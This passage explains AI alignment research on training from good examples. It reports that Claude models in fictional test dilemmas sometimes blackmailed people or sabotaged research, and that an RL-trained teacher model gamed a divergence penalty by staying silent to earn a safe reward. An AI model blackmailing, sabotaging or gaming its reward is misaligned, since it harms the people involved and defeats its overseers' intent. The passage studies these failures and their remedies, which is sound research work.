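Improving the good examples can sometimes achieve what bad examples are meant to achieve. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude models had sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research to reach a goal. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations. This reduced the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%, even though the training situations closely resembled the test.

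When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Increasing this data from about 30 million tokens to 85 million lowered it to about 1%. Only 3 million tokens of much less similar examples, in which the assistant advised a user facing a dilemma, produced the same improvement. The model trained on advice also did better in a separate, broader assessment of its behaviour.

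In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories were specifically about blackmail.

These results weaken the argument that good examples alone can't teach a model what to avoid. Unlike a recorded steering angle, a written explanation can include the reasons the alternatives were wrong, so it supplies some of the information that inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer. But the experiments did not include a model trained on labelled misconduct, so bad examples might have worked as well or added to the gain.

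### Asking for help

However good its examples are, an imitator has to give some probability to actions its demonstrator would never take, because the data can't rule them out in unfamiliar situations. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show how RL can exploit this. Developers often run RL on a language model with a penalty or limit on its Kullback–Leibler divergence from an imitator of human text. This is supposed to keep the model's behaviour close to that of people, but it only keeps it close to the imitator's predictions.

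Suppose the imitator assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to a person starting to repeat a simple action in some strange situation. An RL agent can start doing this for a one-time penalty of $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. After a few repetitions, the imitator predicts that the action will continue, so repeating it adds very little to the penalty. More demonstrations help surprisingly slowly, because new kinds of situation keep arising.

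Cohen and colleagues tested this using Mixtral, an open language model, as both teacher and student. They used RL to reward the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies. With a divergence limit of 20 for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either and an empty reply earned a safe, middling reward. Another AI model preferred the untrained teacher in 89% of comparisons at this limit, and in 85% at a limit of 10.

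A labelled example of silence as bad teaching would discourage this particular habit, but only once somebody had noticed it. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. It keeps a set of candidate models of the demonstrator that fit the data well, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

| Action | Candidate A | Candidate B | Imitator |
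| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Swerve | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accelerate | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | 0.2 |

If one of the candidates describes the real demonstrator correctly, the imitator never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. A policy trained by RL with a finite limit on its divergence from this imitator can't take such an action either. The method thus protects against dangers that nobody has recorded or thought of, which bad demonstrations can't do reliably.

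The exact method is impossible to compute in practice, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that a group of separately trained networks might approximate the candidates, but they hesitate to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic. The imitator should ask for help less often as it learns, but somebody has to be available to answer in time, which is easier to arrange for a chatbot than for a car about to crash.
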